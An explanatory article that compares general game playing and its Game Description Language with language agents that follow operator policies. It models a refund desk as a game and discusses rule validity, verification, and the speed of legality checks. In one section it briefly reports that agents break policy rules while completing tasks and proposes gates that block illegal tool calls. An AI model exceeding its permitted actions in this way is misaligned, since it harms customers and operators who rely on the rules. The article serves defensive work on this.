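# Lessons from general game playing for agents acting under novel written rules

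## General game playing and agents under operator rules

General game playing (GGP) is a branch of artificial intelligence research that builds programs to play games whose formal rules they first see at run time, with no human help. A specialised program such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue relies on its programmers' knowledge of one game, whereas a general game player gets a short time to study the rules before it has to play. Since 2005 researchers have organised much of this work around competitions.

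Language agents face a task that looks similar to general game playing (GGP). A language agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, for instance to look up an order or cancel a booking. The organisation that deploys the agent writes operator rules, which set out what it may and must do. Which GGP results still apply when the rules are prose and the player is a language model?

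### How a match runs

A central program, the game manager, runs each match. It first sends every player a start message with the player's role, the complete rules and two time limits: a start clock for preparation and a play clock for each move. The manager then collects a move from every player, works out the new state of the game, sends every player the others' moves, and repeats this until the game ends. If a player sends an illegal move or runs out of time, the manager plays a random legal move instead.

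Time limits in general game playing have varied. *New Trends in General Game Playing*, a conference tutorial (Thielscher, 2009), uses an example with 1,800 seconds to prepare and 45 seconds per move. IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* (2015) gives 5 or 10 minutes to prepare and one minute per move. In both cases, no programmer can step in to write a strategy for the specific game.

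General game playing is older than the competitions. Jacques Pitrat described a program for a range of chess-like games in 1968, and in 1992 Barney Pell proposed Metagame, in which a program generates new chess-like games for other programs to play. Zillions of Games, a commercial product released in 1998, played games from rule files, and by 2017 its users had written more than 2,500 such files.

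### Rules as logic

The competitions described games to players in the Game Description Language (GDL), a logic language that treats a state as a list of facts and derives everything else from rules about those facts. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines of GDL and chess several hundred. A table of every state and every move could also define a game in principle, but it would be impractical for chess. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) cites a figure of more than 10<sup>40</sup> states for chess.

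Here are some of the lines for tic-tac-toe. The sign `<=` means "if" and `&` means "and". Words that begin with a capital letter are variables.

```
role(xplayer)
role(oplayer)

init(cell(1, 1, blank))      % and eight more like it
init(control(xplayer))

legal(P, mark(Row, Col)) <= true(cell(Row, Col, blank)) & true(control(P))
legal(xplayer, noop)     <= true(control(oplayer))
legal(oplayer, noop)     <= true(control(xplayer))

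next(cell(Row, Col, o))  <= does(oplayer, mark(Row, Col))
next(control(xplayer))   <= true(control(oplayer))

terminal                 <= line(x)
goal(xplayer, 100)       <= line(x)
```

The keyword `role` names the players and `init` lists the facts that hold at the start. `true` marks a fact of the current state, `legal` a permitted move, `does` a move a player has just chosen, and `next` a fact of the following state. `terminal` marks the end of the game, and `goal` gives each player a score from 0 to 100. The game's author made up everything else (`cell`, `control`, `line`). The move `noop` does nothing, but it is necessary in GDL because all players move at every step, even in a game where they take turns.

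Schiffel and Thielscher, in *Specifying Multiagent Environments in the Game Description Language*, set out the recipe for finding the legal moves: write the current state as `true` facts, add them to the rules, and see which `legal` statements follow. Suppose X has just taken the centre square. The state then has ten facts. One is `cell(2, 2, x)`, eight say that the other squares are blank, and the last is `control(oplayer)`. To find out whether O may mark the square in row 1, column 3, put those values into the first `legal` rule:

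```
legal(oplayer, mark(1, 3)) <= true(cell(1, 3, blank)) & true(control(oplayer))
```

Both conditions are among the ten facts, so the move is legal. For the centre square, the same rule requires `cell(2, 2, blank)`, which is not among the facts. No other rule makes that move legal, and GDL treats anything that does not follow from the rules as false, so O may not mark the centre.

Replacing variables with every relevant combination of concrete objects in this way goes by the name of grounding. Two players and nine squares give 18 grounded versions of the rule, and in this position eight of them produce a legal move, all for O. X can only play `noop`. When both players have moved, the manager adds their moves as `does` facts and reads off the next state from the `next` rules. (The full game has further lines that carry untouched squares forward. Without them the rest of the board would vanish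 after each move.)

The names in these rules carry no meaning for the player. Thielscher's tutorial shows tic-tac-toe as the computer receives it, with `cell` and `mark` replaced by unrelated Dutch words. The change makes no difference to the program, because a symbol's meaning depends only on how the rules use it.

*General Game Playing* (Genesereth, 2024) lists what a player must be able to compute: the initial state, the legal moves, the state that follows from a move, the value of a state to each player, and whether the game is over. A game's GDL rules determine all of these, although "value" here means the score at the end. Choosing a good move halfway through a long game is a different problem, and most of the research effort in GGP went into it. An operator is likely to care more about whether an agent follows the rules than about how well it chooses among permitted actions, because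 sending money to the wrong account is more serious than handling a refund a little clumsily.

### Language agents and their tools

A tool call is a short piece of structured text in which the model names a function and supplies its arguments, such as a customer number. Software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the model's prompt. Some tools only read records, but operator rules mostly concern calls to tools that change them.

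*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of such agents in customer service. Its retail shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has six tools that read data and seven that write it. The agent's prompt is a few lines of instruction followed by the shop's whole policy. At each turn the agent may send the customer a message or make a tool call, but not both.

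This arrangement has no equivalent of the game manager's legality check. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes the usual result. The operator shows the model the policy and relies on the model's reasoning for compliance, but the agent breaks a rule while completing the task, and the tool executes the call without raising an error. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. The model reads the rules before it has retrieved the records that determine which rules apply. Later it has to find the relevant record again in a growing transcript, and it may act on a stale fact or without a fact it needs. The resulting call can violate the policy even if its function name is valid and its arguments are well-formed.

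### A refund desk in GDL

The retail policy of τ²-bench runs to several pages, but three of its rules are enough to model a small refund desk. The agent must authenticate the customer. It must get an explicit "yes" before it changes any record. And it must send a refund to the original payment method. (The benchmark also accepts a gift card that the customer already holds. The version below drops that exception.)

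```
role(agent)
role(customer)
email(ana, ana_mail)
email(ben, ben_mail)
method(giftcard)
method(creditcard)
init(paid(o1, ana, giftcard))

legal(R, wait)                 <= role(R)
legal(customer, give(E))       <= email(C, E)
legal(customer, confirm(O, M)) <= true(paid(O, C, P)) & method(M)
legal(agent, look_up(E))       <= true(given(E))
legal(agent, close)
legal(agent, refund(O, M))     <= true(paid(O, C, M)) &
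                                  true(authenticated(C)) &
                                  true(confirmed(O, M))

next(given(E))         <= does(customer, give(E))
next(given(E))         <= true(given(E))
next(authenticated(C)) <= does(agent, look_up(E)) & email(C, E)
next(authenticated(C)) <= true(authenticated(C))
next(confirmed(O, M))  <= does(customer, confirm(O, M))
next(paid(O, C, M))    <= true(paid(O, C, M))
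next(refunded(O))      <= does(agent, refund(O, M))
next(closed)           <= does(agent, close)

terminal     <= true(refunded(O))
terminal     <= true(closed)
goal(R, 100) <= role(R) & true(refunded(O))
goal(R, 0)   <= role(R) & true(closed)
```

The rule for `refund` requires the refund to go to the original payment method without a separate line saying so, because the variable `M` appears in both `refund(O, M)` and `paid(O, C, M)`. The prose policy needs a separate sentence to stop Ben from authenticating himself and then collecting the refund for Ana's order, but here the variable `C` prevents this by tying the order to the authenticated customer.

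Suppose Ana paid for order `o1` with a gift card. She has given her email address, the agent has looked her up, and she has just agreed to a refund on her credit card. The call `refund(o1, creditcard)` fails because she did not pay by credit card, though the shop's software on its own might well have accepted the credit card number. The call `refund(o1, giftcard)` also fails, because she has not agreed to it. The agent may wait, look her up again or close the case. If Ana now confirms the gift card, the second call becomes legal.

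Writing the rules out like this forces the author to settle questions that the prose leaves open, such as how long a "yes" lasts. In the listing it covers only the agent's next move, since no line carries `confirmed` forward. Another author could let it cover a batch of changes, and Yu and colleagues count violations of such a clause under both a strict and a batch reading. The translation can also introduce serious errors. When Yu and colleagues had a language model turn "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule, the result blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the user, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. At the refund desk, the same mistake would add `authenticated(C)` to the conditions for `look_up`, which would make refunds impossible.

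### How far the comparison goes

Schiffel and Thielscher proved that GDL can describe a large class of multi-agent settings, not only board games, and they suggested online marketplaces as an application. But the refund desk above is a simplified model of a real one, and several parts of the analogy with game playing are only approximate.

| Part of a game | Part of the refund desk | Match |
|---|---|---|
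| Rules in GDL | Operator rules in prose | **Partial:** prose has no single fixed reading |
| `role` | Agent and customer | **Partial:** a customer can type anything |
| `init` | Records when the conversation opens | Good |
| `true` | Records, plus what has happened in the conversation | **Partial:** the agent sees only some of it |
| `legal` | Permitted tool calls | Good, though messages to the customer fall outside it |
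| `does` and `next` | A tool call and its effect on the records | Good |
| `terminal` | End of the conversation | Good |
| `goal` | A customer served within the rules | **Partial:** the policy gives no score |
| Game manager | Software that runs the tools | **Partial:** it may run a forbidden call |
| Start clock | Time before the agent goes into service | **Partial:** the operator sets it and can help |

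The largest difference between general game playing and acting under operator rules is that operators write their rules in prose. A general game player can ignore what the words in its rules mean, but a language model relies on their meaning. When a model reads "refund" in a shop's policy, it draws on what it has learned about refunds elsewhere. This probably helps when the policy is vague, and it may hurt when the shop's rule is unusual. People who have tried to formalise law have found that ambiguity is a problem for human readers too.

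GDL originally covered only deterministic games in which players have complete information about the state. Thielscher called this a fundamental limitation in *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games* (2010) and developed an extension. A refund agent never has complete information. It knows an order only after a tool has returned it, and it learns what the customer wants by asking. `authenticated` and `confirmed` are facts about the conversation that may not be in the shop's database, so software has to record them before any program can check the refund rule.

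An operator can supply the missing legality check by adding a gate, a program that allows or blocks each proposed tool call by fixed rules, without calling a model. The game manager replaces an illegal move with a random legal one to keep the match going. A gate cannot do the same, because a random tool call could have real consequences, such as refunding the wrong customer. It has to block the call and leave the agent to find another way.

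The last row of the table favours the operator. The GGP player has minutes to prepare and no human help, whereas a shop knows its own policy long before the first customer arrives. Although the rules may be new to the model, the shop's staff therefore have time to translate them into code, test the result and correct it.

GGP researchers hoped early on for this kind of transfer. Thielscher's 2009 tutorial ended with a vision of players that take their rules in natural language. In 2013 Genesereth and Björnsson wrote that GGP technology had not yet found widespread use outside the field. Two years later Genesereth told IEEE Spectrum that the group was looking at applications "in any situation with a set of rules that needs to be followed", with corporate and government rules in mind. Language models change the problem because they can read the policy as the operator wrote it, but that doesn't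 guarantee they can reliably work out what it permits, the way the simplest GGP player does for tic-tac-toe.

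## What the theory of game descriptions guarantees

A simple player can be reliable at tic-tac-toe because a valid GDL text has exactly one meaning. Two correct programs given the same rules and state produce the same list of legal moves, which isn't guaranteed when the rules are a policy written in prose.

GDL rules are clauses of a logic program. A clause has a head and a list of conditions, and the head holds whenever all the conditions do. The program starts from the plain facts, adds every head whose conditions it has established, and repeats until nothing new appears. Anything it has not derived by then is false, so nobody has to write down that Ben is unauthenticated. A reader of GDL rules therefore never has to guess what an omission means, as a reader of a shop's prose policy does when the policy doesn't mention partial refunds.

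### Facts that no rule carries forward

A player also derives each new state from scratch, so a fact disappears unless a `next` rule preserves it. Strass (2026), in *Game Description Language*, a set of lecture slides, warns students to write this persistence out explicitly. Tic-tac-toe needs three rules for it, in which `distinct` means that two terms differ:

```
next(cell(Row, Col, Mark))  <= true(cell(Row, Col, Mark)) & distinct(Mark, blank)
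next(cell(Row, Col, blank)) <= true(cell(Row, Col, blank)) &
                               does(P, mark(I, J)) & distinct(Row, I)
next(cell(Row, Col, blank)) <= true(cell(Row, Col, blank)) &
                               does(P, mark(I, J)) & distinct(Col, J)
```

Suppose the author forgets them and X takes the centre. The next state then has only two facts, `cell(2, 2, x)` and `control(oplayer)`. It has no facts about the other eight squares, not even that they are blank. O cannot mark any of them, since `mark` requires a blank square, and cannot play `noop`, since that requires X to have control. After one move, O has no legal move, although the game has not ended.

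The same mistake is harder to notice at the refund desk. Without the line that carries `paid` forward, Ana's order no longer counts as paid after the first step, so no refund ever becomes legal. Nothing crashes, because the agent can still wait or close the case.

### What makes a description valid

GDL guarantees a single meaning only for texts that obey certain restrictions on their form. Haufe, Schiffel and Thielscher, in *Automated Verification of State Sequence Invariants in General Game Playing*, set out the restrictions with examples of invalid rules from a board game. Here are similar examples for the refund desk, where `~` means "not":

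```
% unsafe variables
legal(agent, refund(O, M)) <= true(authenticated(C))

% a circle through negation
approved(O) <= order(O) & ~flagged(O)
flagged(O)  <= order(O) & ~approved(O)

% unlimited recursion
order(copy(O)) <= order(O)

% legality that depends on a simultaneous move
legal(agent, close) <= ~does(customer, wait)
```

**Safe variables.** Every variable in a clause must occur in at least one condition that isn't negated. In the `refund` rule above, `O` and `M` occur in no condition, so once any customer had authenticated, the agent could make a refund with any values for them, including `refund(ben, ana_mail)`. Because GDL terms can nest inside one another, the list of legal moves would also be infinite.

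**Stratified negation** means that no predicate may depend on its own negation, directly or through other rules. Suppose an order is approved if it is not flagged, and flagged if it is not approved. Order `o1` could then be either approved and not flagged or flagged and not approved, and the rules give no way to choose. Without such circles, a program can work in layers, settling `flagged` completely before it applies any rule that contains `~flagged`, so the result is unique.

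**Limited recursion.** The `copy` rule turns `o1` into `copy(o1)`, then `copy(copy(o1))`, and so on without end. GDL allows recursion, but if a condition depends on the head of its own rule, each of the condition's arguments must contain no variables, reappear unchanged as an argument of the head, or occur in another condition that doesn't depend on the head. Here the condition has `O` but the head has `copy(O)`, so the rule is invalid.

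GDL also forbids `legal` from depending on `does`, because all players move at once. Under the last rule above, the agent would need to know what the customer is doing at that moment to tell whether it may close the case.

Haufe and colleagues proved that under these restrictions the initial state is finite, and so is every state that follows from a finite one. A computer can therefore always work out the legal moves in a given state.

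A valid text can still have a meaning that its author did not intend. Compare two ways of ending a game when the board is full:

```
terminal <= ~open
open     <= true(cell(Row, Col, blank))

terminal <= index(Row) & index(Col) & ~true(cell(Row, Col, blank))
```

The upper version ends the game when no blank squares remain. The lower version ends it as soon as any square is filled, which happens on the first move. Both are valid GDL. The organisers of the 2006 competition used a description of Othello with a similar defect, and nobody noticed until the event, where it confused the players' programmers and then the organisers.

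### Termination, playability and winnability

The competitions required more of a game than valid syntax.

- **Termination:** every sequence of legal joint moves from the start reaches a terminal state after finitely many steps.
- **Playability:** every player has at least one legal move in every reachable state that is not terminal.
- **Winnability:** a game is weakly winnable if, for every player, some sequence of joint moves leads to that player's highest score. It is strongly winnable if some player can get there by its own moves, whatever the others do.

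The competitions required weak winnability of every game and strong winnability of single-player games.

The refund desk is playable, because everyone may always wait. It is not guaranteed to terminate, because the agent and the customer can wait forever. A step counter that closes the case after, say, 50 moves would fix this. The desk is weakly winnable in three joint moves. Ana gives her email address, the agent looks her up while she confirms the gift card, and the agent makes the refund. The agent cannot force this outcome, since Ana may never confirm.

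No general procedure can decide these properties from the text. The restriction on recursion bounds the facts in one state, but they can still grow as the game goes on. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a tape position moves from `X` to `succ(X)` at every step. This provides an unlimited tape, so a GDL game can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If the game ends exactly when the machine halts, a test for termination would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. A test for playability would also solve it if the player runs out of legal moves when the machine halts.

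In *On the Complexity of General Game Playing*, Bonnet and Saffidine propose a stronger restriction that closes this gap. When checking for recursion, it treats every `next` fact as a possible `true` fact and every `legal` move as a possible `does` fact, which bounds the size of terms over the whole game. The restriction excludes few games in practice, since every syntactically correct game in a collection of more than 500 from past competitions satisfies it.

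Even then the questions can be very hard. Bonnet and Saffidine worked out the cost of deciding whether a given player has a winning strategy:

| Kind of description | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded number of variables, nearly all facts change at most once | NP | PSPACE |
| Bounded number of variables | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Any number of variables, nearly all facts change at most once | NEXPTIME | EXPSPACE |
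| Any number of variables, bounded terms | EXPSPACE | 2EXPTIME |
| No stronger restriction | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Each entry names the class for which the problem is complete, meaning that the problem is among the hardest in that class. Every known method for NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. EXPTIME-complete problems provably require exponential time, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems provably require doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

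Finding the legal moves in a single state is much easier. It takes polynomial time if the number of variables is bounded, as it is at the refund desk, but it is EXPTIME-complete if the number is unlimited. These are worst-case results, and the speed of real engines has to be measured. Checking each proposed tool call requires only the legal moves in the current state, while determining in advance whether the rules can ever trap the agent is one of the hard problems.

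### Proof without visiting every state

Many useful properties are invariants, which hold in every reachable state. Early players usually tested them by playing random games and watching for a violation. *Verification of General Games with QBF Solvers* (He, Saffidine and Thielscher, 2025) calls this unreliable. A player that acts on a false belief about a game may fail to win when it could have.

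Schiffel and Thielscher, in *Automated Theorem Proving for General Game Playing*, replaced sampling with proof by induction. The invariant must hold at the start, and every legal joint move must preserve it. They checked both conditions with an answer-set solver, a program that searches for consistent ways to fill in the choices that a set of logical rules leaves open. Each one it finds is called an answer set.

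Take the claim that exactly one player has control in tic-tac-toe. At the start only `control(xplayer)` holds, so the claim is true there. For the induction step, the solver looks for a counterexample:

1. Choose any combination of facts as the current state.
2. Discard it unless exactly one player has control.
3. Choose one move for each player, and discard the combination if either move is illegal.
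4. Derive the next state.
5. Discard the combination if exactly one player has control there too.

No counterexample remains after the fifth step, because `control(xplayer)` alone always leads to `control(oplayer)` alone, and vice versa. The claim therefore holds in every reachable state, and the solver did not have to play through the game to prove it.

The drawback is that the first step also produces states that no match could reach. When Schiffel and Thielscher tried to prove that each square has only one content, the solver returned a state in which both players had control and both marked the same square, so that it held an X and an O at once. The counterexample disappeared when they added the fact they had already proved, that only one player has control. A successful proof is therefore conclusive, but a proof may fail only because the prover lacks some other fact.

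Schiffel and Thielscher reported the prover's results for 12 competition games. Ten of these had a control feature, and the prover showed that it was unique in all ten, taking at most 0.12 seconds for each. It also proved eight of the 12 games zero-sum. Proving that each square of the board has a single content was much harder. The prover succeeded in only four games and exceeded a one-gigabyte memory limit in five others.

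Haufe and colleagues extended the method to claims about successive states, for example that a piece stays where a player has put it. They also had the solver test many claims in one run. Their formula for playability is:

```
not terminal  ⇒  for every role R there is a move M such that legal(R, M)
```

They tried it on 19 games. The prover established playability in nine. In nine others, including a bidding version of tic-tac-toe, it found a state that violated the formula, though that state may not be reachable. On checkers, it hit the 100-second time limit. The completed runs, which also tested whether players take turns, took between 0.08 and 18 seconds, short enough to fit in a competition's preparation time.

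Quarto, a board game in which each player picks the piece that the opponent must place, is among the nine failures even though it is playable. The formula fails in a state where a player must place a piece but nobody has picked one, which never happens in the real game. The test is therefore most useful when someone can judge whether the counterexample could happen. An operator can ask staff who know the policy, whereas a program in a competition has nobody to ask.

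When claims look several moves ahead, playability also has to be proved on its own before it is assumed in other proofs. The basic method ignores sequences that get stuck, so a false claim may pass if its only counterexample is a dead end. Haufe and colleagues show this with a three-line game: one player, one initial fact `f`, and one move that is legal while `f` holds. No rule preserves `f`, so the player is stuck after the first move. Yet the method accepts playability for this game if it is combined with another claim that looks one move ahead.

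Invariants of this kind cannot express what a player can force. He and colleagues answer such questions up to a fixed number of moves, such as whether X can win within five further moves whatever O does, or whether a game must end within *n* steps. They translate the question into a formula that alternates "there is a move" with "for every reply", and pass it to a solver built for such formulas. For grounded rules, fixing the number of moves makes the problem decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete and can still take a lot of computation.

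### A deadlock at the refund desk

Yu and colleagues' mistranslated policy, which blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated, makes a good test case. At the refund desk the mistake changes one rule:

```
legal(agent, look_up(E)) <= true(given(E)) & true(authenticated(C))
```

The playability test does not catch it. The agent may still wait or close the case in every state, and the customer may wait, so the formula holds and the prover would report success. The test fails only if the author applies the new condition to all the agent's moves, including `wait` and `close`, because the agent then has no legal move at the start.

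The new rule makes the game no longer winnable. To prove this, we can show by induction that no customer is ever authenticated. This is true at the start, because no `init` line authenticates anyone. In any state where no customer is authenticated, `look_up` is illegal, and only `look_up` can authenticate a customer, so no customer is authenticated in the next state either. Since `refund` requires authentication, no refund can ever happen and neither player can score 100.

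The faulty rules would pass a check that looks only for forbidden actions. "No refund goes to an unauthenticated customer" is true at this desk because nobody gets a refund. An operator therefore needs at least one test that the agent can do its job. The simplest is to replay the three joint moves that led to Ana's refund and confirm that each is still legal. With the new rule, the replay fails at `look_up`.

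A stricter version of the playability test would also find the fault. It would require the agent to have a legal move besides waiting and closing whenever the case is open and the customer has given an email address. The original desk passes, because `given` is enough to permit `look_up`. The faulty desk fails as soon as Ana has typed her address, and real customers would reach that state every day. Studies of compiled policies have found such deadlocks in practice.

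### Legal moves when the state is hidden

The results so far mostly concern players who can see the whole state. GDL-II, Thielscher's extension of the language, removes this restriction by adding two keywords. `random` names a player that chooses among its legal moves with equal probability, which covers dice and shuffled cards. `sees(R, P)` specifies what a player `R` perceives after a joint move. The game manager now sends each player only its own percepts instead of everyone's moves. Thielscher (2011) proved in *The General Game Playing Description Language Is Universal* that GDL-II can describe any extensive-form game, which is game theory's general model of play as a tree of moves with limits on what each player knows.

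The rules still determine exactly which moves are legal in the true state, and the game manager can compute them, but a player may be unable to. *Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information* (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2014) gives the exact condition under which all players always know their legal moves. Two histories of play are indistinguishable to a player who made the same moves and received the same percepts at every step of both. The condition is that whenever two histories are indistinguishable to a player, that player has the same legal moves at the end of both.

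Their version of the Monty Hall problem meets this condition. `random` hides a car behind one of three doors while the contestant picks a door. `random` then opens another door, and the contestant may switch. She sees only which door opens. She always knows her legal moves, because they depend on the step of the game, which she can count, but she never learns whether she has won.

In Krieg-Tictactoe, players cannot see each other's marks, so if only blank squares were legal, a player could not tell which moves were allowed. Schiffel and Thielscher therefore make it legal to *try* any square that the player does not own and has not tried before. A separate condition determines whether the attempt is valid. If the square is occupied, the board stays as it was, the game records the attempt, and the same player moves again.

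Checking the condition for a new game generally requires going through all possible histories. A designer can avoid this search by adding `sees` rules that show players their legal moves directly. Haufe and Thielscher, in *Automated verification of epistemic properties for general game playing*, extended the induction proofs to claims about what players know.

The refund desk of the first listing gives away Ana's payment method in its `init` line, which every player can read. To make the desk more realistic, let `random` choose the method in the first step and show the agent nothing. Ana then authenticates and agrees to a refund on her gift card. If she paid by gift card, `refund(o1, giftcard)` is legal, and if she paid by credit card it is not. The agent has seen the same things in both cases, so it cannot know. One extra rule lets the lookup return the order:

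```
sees(agent, paid(O, C, M)) <= does(agent, look_up(E)) & email(C, E) &
                              true(paid(O, C, M))
```

The agent also has to see what the customer types and confirms. If it does, it has every fact it needs in time, because no refund is legal before the lookup. The formal condition assumes a player that remembers all its percepts and draws every conclusion from them, which a language model may not manage in a long conversation.

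The alternative is to follow Krieg-Tictactoe and separate attempts from valid moves. The agent may propose any call, and a gate with access to the full records decides whether the call takes effect. The agent needn't know in advance which calls are legal, though every blocked attempt uses up a turn.

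## Measurements of how fast rules yield legal moves

A gate must check whether a call is legal each time the agent proposes one. General game players do similar work far more often. Most of the successful ones use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which picks a move by simulating many continuations, and for every simulated move the engine must list the legal moves and compute the new state. A faster engine lets the player examine more of the game in the same time, so researchers have put a lot of effort into measuring engine speed.

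An engine can prove which moves are legal when the player asks. It can also ground the rules in advance and turn them into a circuit, or compile them to machine code. Some researchers have instead replaced GDL with languages that are easier to run fast.

### Proof on demand

The simplest engine hands the rules to Prolog, a programming language that answers a question by searching for a proof. Suppose X has just taken the centre in tic-tac-toe and the engine asks which squares O may mark. The relevant rule is:

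```
legal(P, mark(Row, Col)) <= true(cell(Row, Col, blank)) & true(control(P))
```

Prolog sets `P` to `oplayer` and looks for a fact that fits the first condition. It finds `cell(1, 1, blank)`, confirms `control(oplayer)` and returns `mark(1, 1)`. Then it goes back for the next blank square and repeats this until it has found all eight.

If the engine runs the same query for X, Prolog again finds eight blank squares and fails eight times, because X does not have control. If the two conditions were swapped, it would fail once and stop. A GDL engine can swap them because the order of conditions has no meaning in GDL.

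With proof on demand, Prolog repeats all this matching in the next state, although only one square has changed. Saffidine wrote in *General Game Playing and the Game Description Language* that the raw speed of Prolog-based players was several orders of magnitude slower than that of an engine written for one game, and complained that the lack of fast GDL compilers was keeping people out of the field. In *Efficient Grounding of Game Descriptions with Tabling*, Vittaut and Méhat (2014) cite Yngvi Björnsson and Stephan Schiffel's comparison of six GDL engines. All six were at least two to three orders of magnitude slower than hand-written versions of the games, and the two fastest used Prolog.

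### Grounding the rules before play

An engine can avoid much of the repeated matching by replacing the variables with specific values once, before the game starts, but the number of combinations makes this difficult. Thielscher's tutorial writes a chess move as `move(U, V, X, Y)`, where the variables are the file and rank of the start square and of the end square, which gives 8<sup>4</sup> = 4,096 combinations. If the move also includes one of the 12 kinds of piece (six for each colour), there are 12 × 8<sup>4</sup> = 49,152.

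Most of these can never occur. No knight moves from one corner of the board to the opposite one, and no white pawn moves backwards. Counting the pairs of squares that each piece could connect in a single move on an otherwise helpful board gives a much smaller total:

| Piece | Possible moves for one colour |
|---|---|
| Queen | 1,456 |
| Rook | 896 |
| Bishop | 560 |
| King, without castling | 420 |
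| Knight | 336 |
| Pawn, without promotion | 118 |
| **Total** | **3,786** |

Both colours together have 7,572 moves, about 15% of the original 49,152. (Castling and promotion can have move terms of their own, as promotion does in Thielscher's version.)

An engine that has never seen chess finds these moves by reachability analysis. In tic-tac-toe the analysis goes like this:

1. Start with the `init` facts. There are ten: nine blank squares and `control(xplayer)`.
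2. Find every move that some rule permits, given the facts collected so far. X has nine marks and O has `noop`.
3. Add every fact that those moves could produce. The set gains nine squares with an X and `control(oplayer)`, which makes 20 facts.
4. Repeat. The second round adds O's nine marks, X's `noop` and nine squares with an O. The third round adds nothing, so the analysis stops.

The analysis ends with 29 facts and 20 moves. Facts never leave the set, so after the first round it contains both `cell(2, 2, blank)` and `cell(2, 2, x)`, which are never true together in a real state. The engine also ignores negated conditions at this stage, since a fact in the set may still be false in some state. Because of these shortcuts, the result can include moves that never become legal, but it always includes every move that does. For a white pawn in chess, the analysis starts on the second rank and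 only adds squares further up the board, so it never produces a pawn on the first rank or any move from there.

Some conditions don't depend on the state, such as whether two squares are a knight's move apart. The engine can evaluate these in advance and leave them out of the grounded rules. It drops a condition if it is true and the whole rule if it is false.

Repeating the rounds can be slow. Many game descriptions have a counter that ends the match after, say, 100 steps, and each round of the analysis adds only one value of the counter, so the 50-move limit suggested for the refund desk would take about 50 rounds. Vittaut and Méhat avoided this by using a Prolog system with tabling, which stores and reuses the answer to every sub-question, so one query produces the whole set.

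### When grounding fails

Vittaut and Méhat tried their method on the 246 games active on a server in Dresden in February 2014, using one core of a 2.4 GHz Xeon processor. For 240 of the games, the program first had to compute the possible facts and moves, because the descriptions did not list them. The single query succeeded for 238 of these and crashed the Prolog system on two versions of Othello. On 13 games, the method with repeated rounds was still running after 30 minutes.

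The program then grounded 243 of the 246 games, and the researchers stopped it after 30 minutes on the other three. Grounding took less than a second for 72% of the games and less than a minute for 94%, not counting the time for the first stage. Peter Kissmann and Stefan Edelkamp had earlier tested two methods on 171 games. In under a minute per game, they grounded 96 with Prolog and 90 with a method that traces how the arguments of different rules depend on each other. On the grounded games they tested, a Monte Carlo search with grounded rules expanded about 4 to 250 times as many positions as one with ungrounded rules.

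Memory is the other limit. Vittaut and Méhat measured about 500 megabytes for every million grounded rules, on a computer with 520 gigabytes. The games that took more than a minute all had over ten million grounded rules and facts, which would need roughly five gigabytes or more. They also compared their program with the grounder in GGP-Base, a free set of Java libraries for building players, on an older computer with two gigabytes of memory. GGP-Base ran out of memory on four-player Chinese checkers, which their program grounded in 14.9 seconds. GGP-Base took 115 seconds to ground the board game Breakthrough, while their program took 5.5 seconds.

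The size of a grounded game depends heavily on how its author wrote the rules. A rule with six variables that each range over 64 squares has 64<sup>6</sup>, or about 69 billion, combinations. If none could be pruned, they would fill some 34 terabytes at Vittaut and Méhat's rate. Splitting such a rule into several with fewer variables can make the problem manageable. Descriptions of Breakthrough on two servers differed slightly, in how loosely they listed the possible moves, but one produced 20 times as many grounded rules as the other.

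### A propositional network for one square

Once the rules are grounded, an engine can turn them into a propositional network. Each fact, move and conclusion becomes a wire that is true or false, and logic gates connect the wires. A component called a transition delays its input by one step, which moves the network from one state to the next.

This is the part of the tic-tac-toe network that decides whether O may mark the square in row 1, column 3:

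```
cell(1,3,blank) ------------+
                            AND --- legal(oplayer, mark(1,3))
control(oplayer) -----------+

does(oplayer, mark(1,3)) ---+
                            OR ---- transition --- cell(1,3,o)
cell(1,3,o) ----------------+

cell(1,3,blank) ------------+
                            AND --- transition --- cell(1,3,blank)
a mark on another square ---+

control(oplayer) ------------------ transition --- control(xplayer)
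control(xplayer) ------------------ transition --- control(oplayer)
```

The first AND comes from the `legal` rule. The OR combines two `next` rules, under which the square has an O if O marks it now or if it already had one. "A mark on another square" stands for a larger OR over 16 possible moves, eight for each player.

X has taken the centre and O is to move. Both inputs of the first AND are 1, so its output is 1 and the move is legal. O chooses it, and the engine sets `does(oplayer, mark(1,3))` to 1 and O's other marks to 0. The OR now gives 1. The second AND gives 0, because nobody is marking another square. When the transitions pass their values on, the wires change as follows:

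| Wire | Before O's move | After O's move |
|---|---|---|
| `cell(1,3,blank)` | 1 | 0 |
| `cell(1,3,o)` | 0 | 1 |
| `control(oplayer)` | 1 | 0 |
| `control(xplayer)` | 0 | 1 |
| `legal(oplayer, mark(1,3))` | 1 | 0 |
| `legal(xplayer, mark(1,3))` | 0 | 0 |

X has control but cannot mark the square, because it is no longer blank. The engine worked this out without matching any variables. *GGP with Advanced Reasoning and Board Knowledge Discovery* (2014) explains that the network also keeps its state between turns, so the players' moves are the only new input.

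### Speeds of propositional networks

Sironi and Winands (2017), in *Optimizing Propositional Networks*, compared a propositional network with the GGP-Base Prover, which interprets GDL directly. They used 13 games, or strictly nine games, since five of the 13 were Chinese checkers with different numbers of players. Programs that chose moves by random simulation played at least 100 matches of each game, with ten seconds per move on a 2.2 GHz Opteron processor. The speed is the number of states visited, divided by the search time over the whole match. Here are six of the games:

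| Game | Prover (states/s) | Prover with cache | Network (states/s) | Network with cache | Components | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 1,650 | 287,380 | 225,127 | 547,398 | 239 | 1.6 s |
| Connect Four | 180 | 2,455 | 122,325 | 207,508 | 1,056 | 2.5 s |
| Breakthrough | 235 | 241 | 56,275 | 51,569 | 5,836 | 4.3 s |
| Skirmish | 26 | 4,081 | 2,997 | 3,946 | 61,552 | 12.6 s |
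| Othello | 3.2 | 5,502 | 649 | 80,328 | 206,846 | 38 s |
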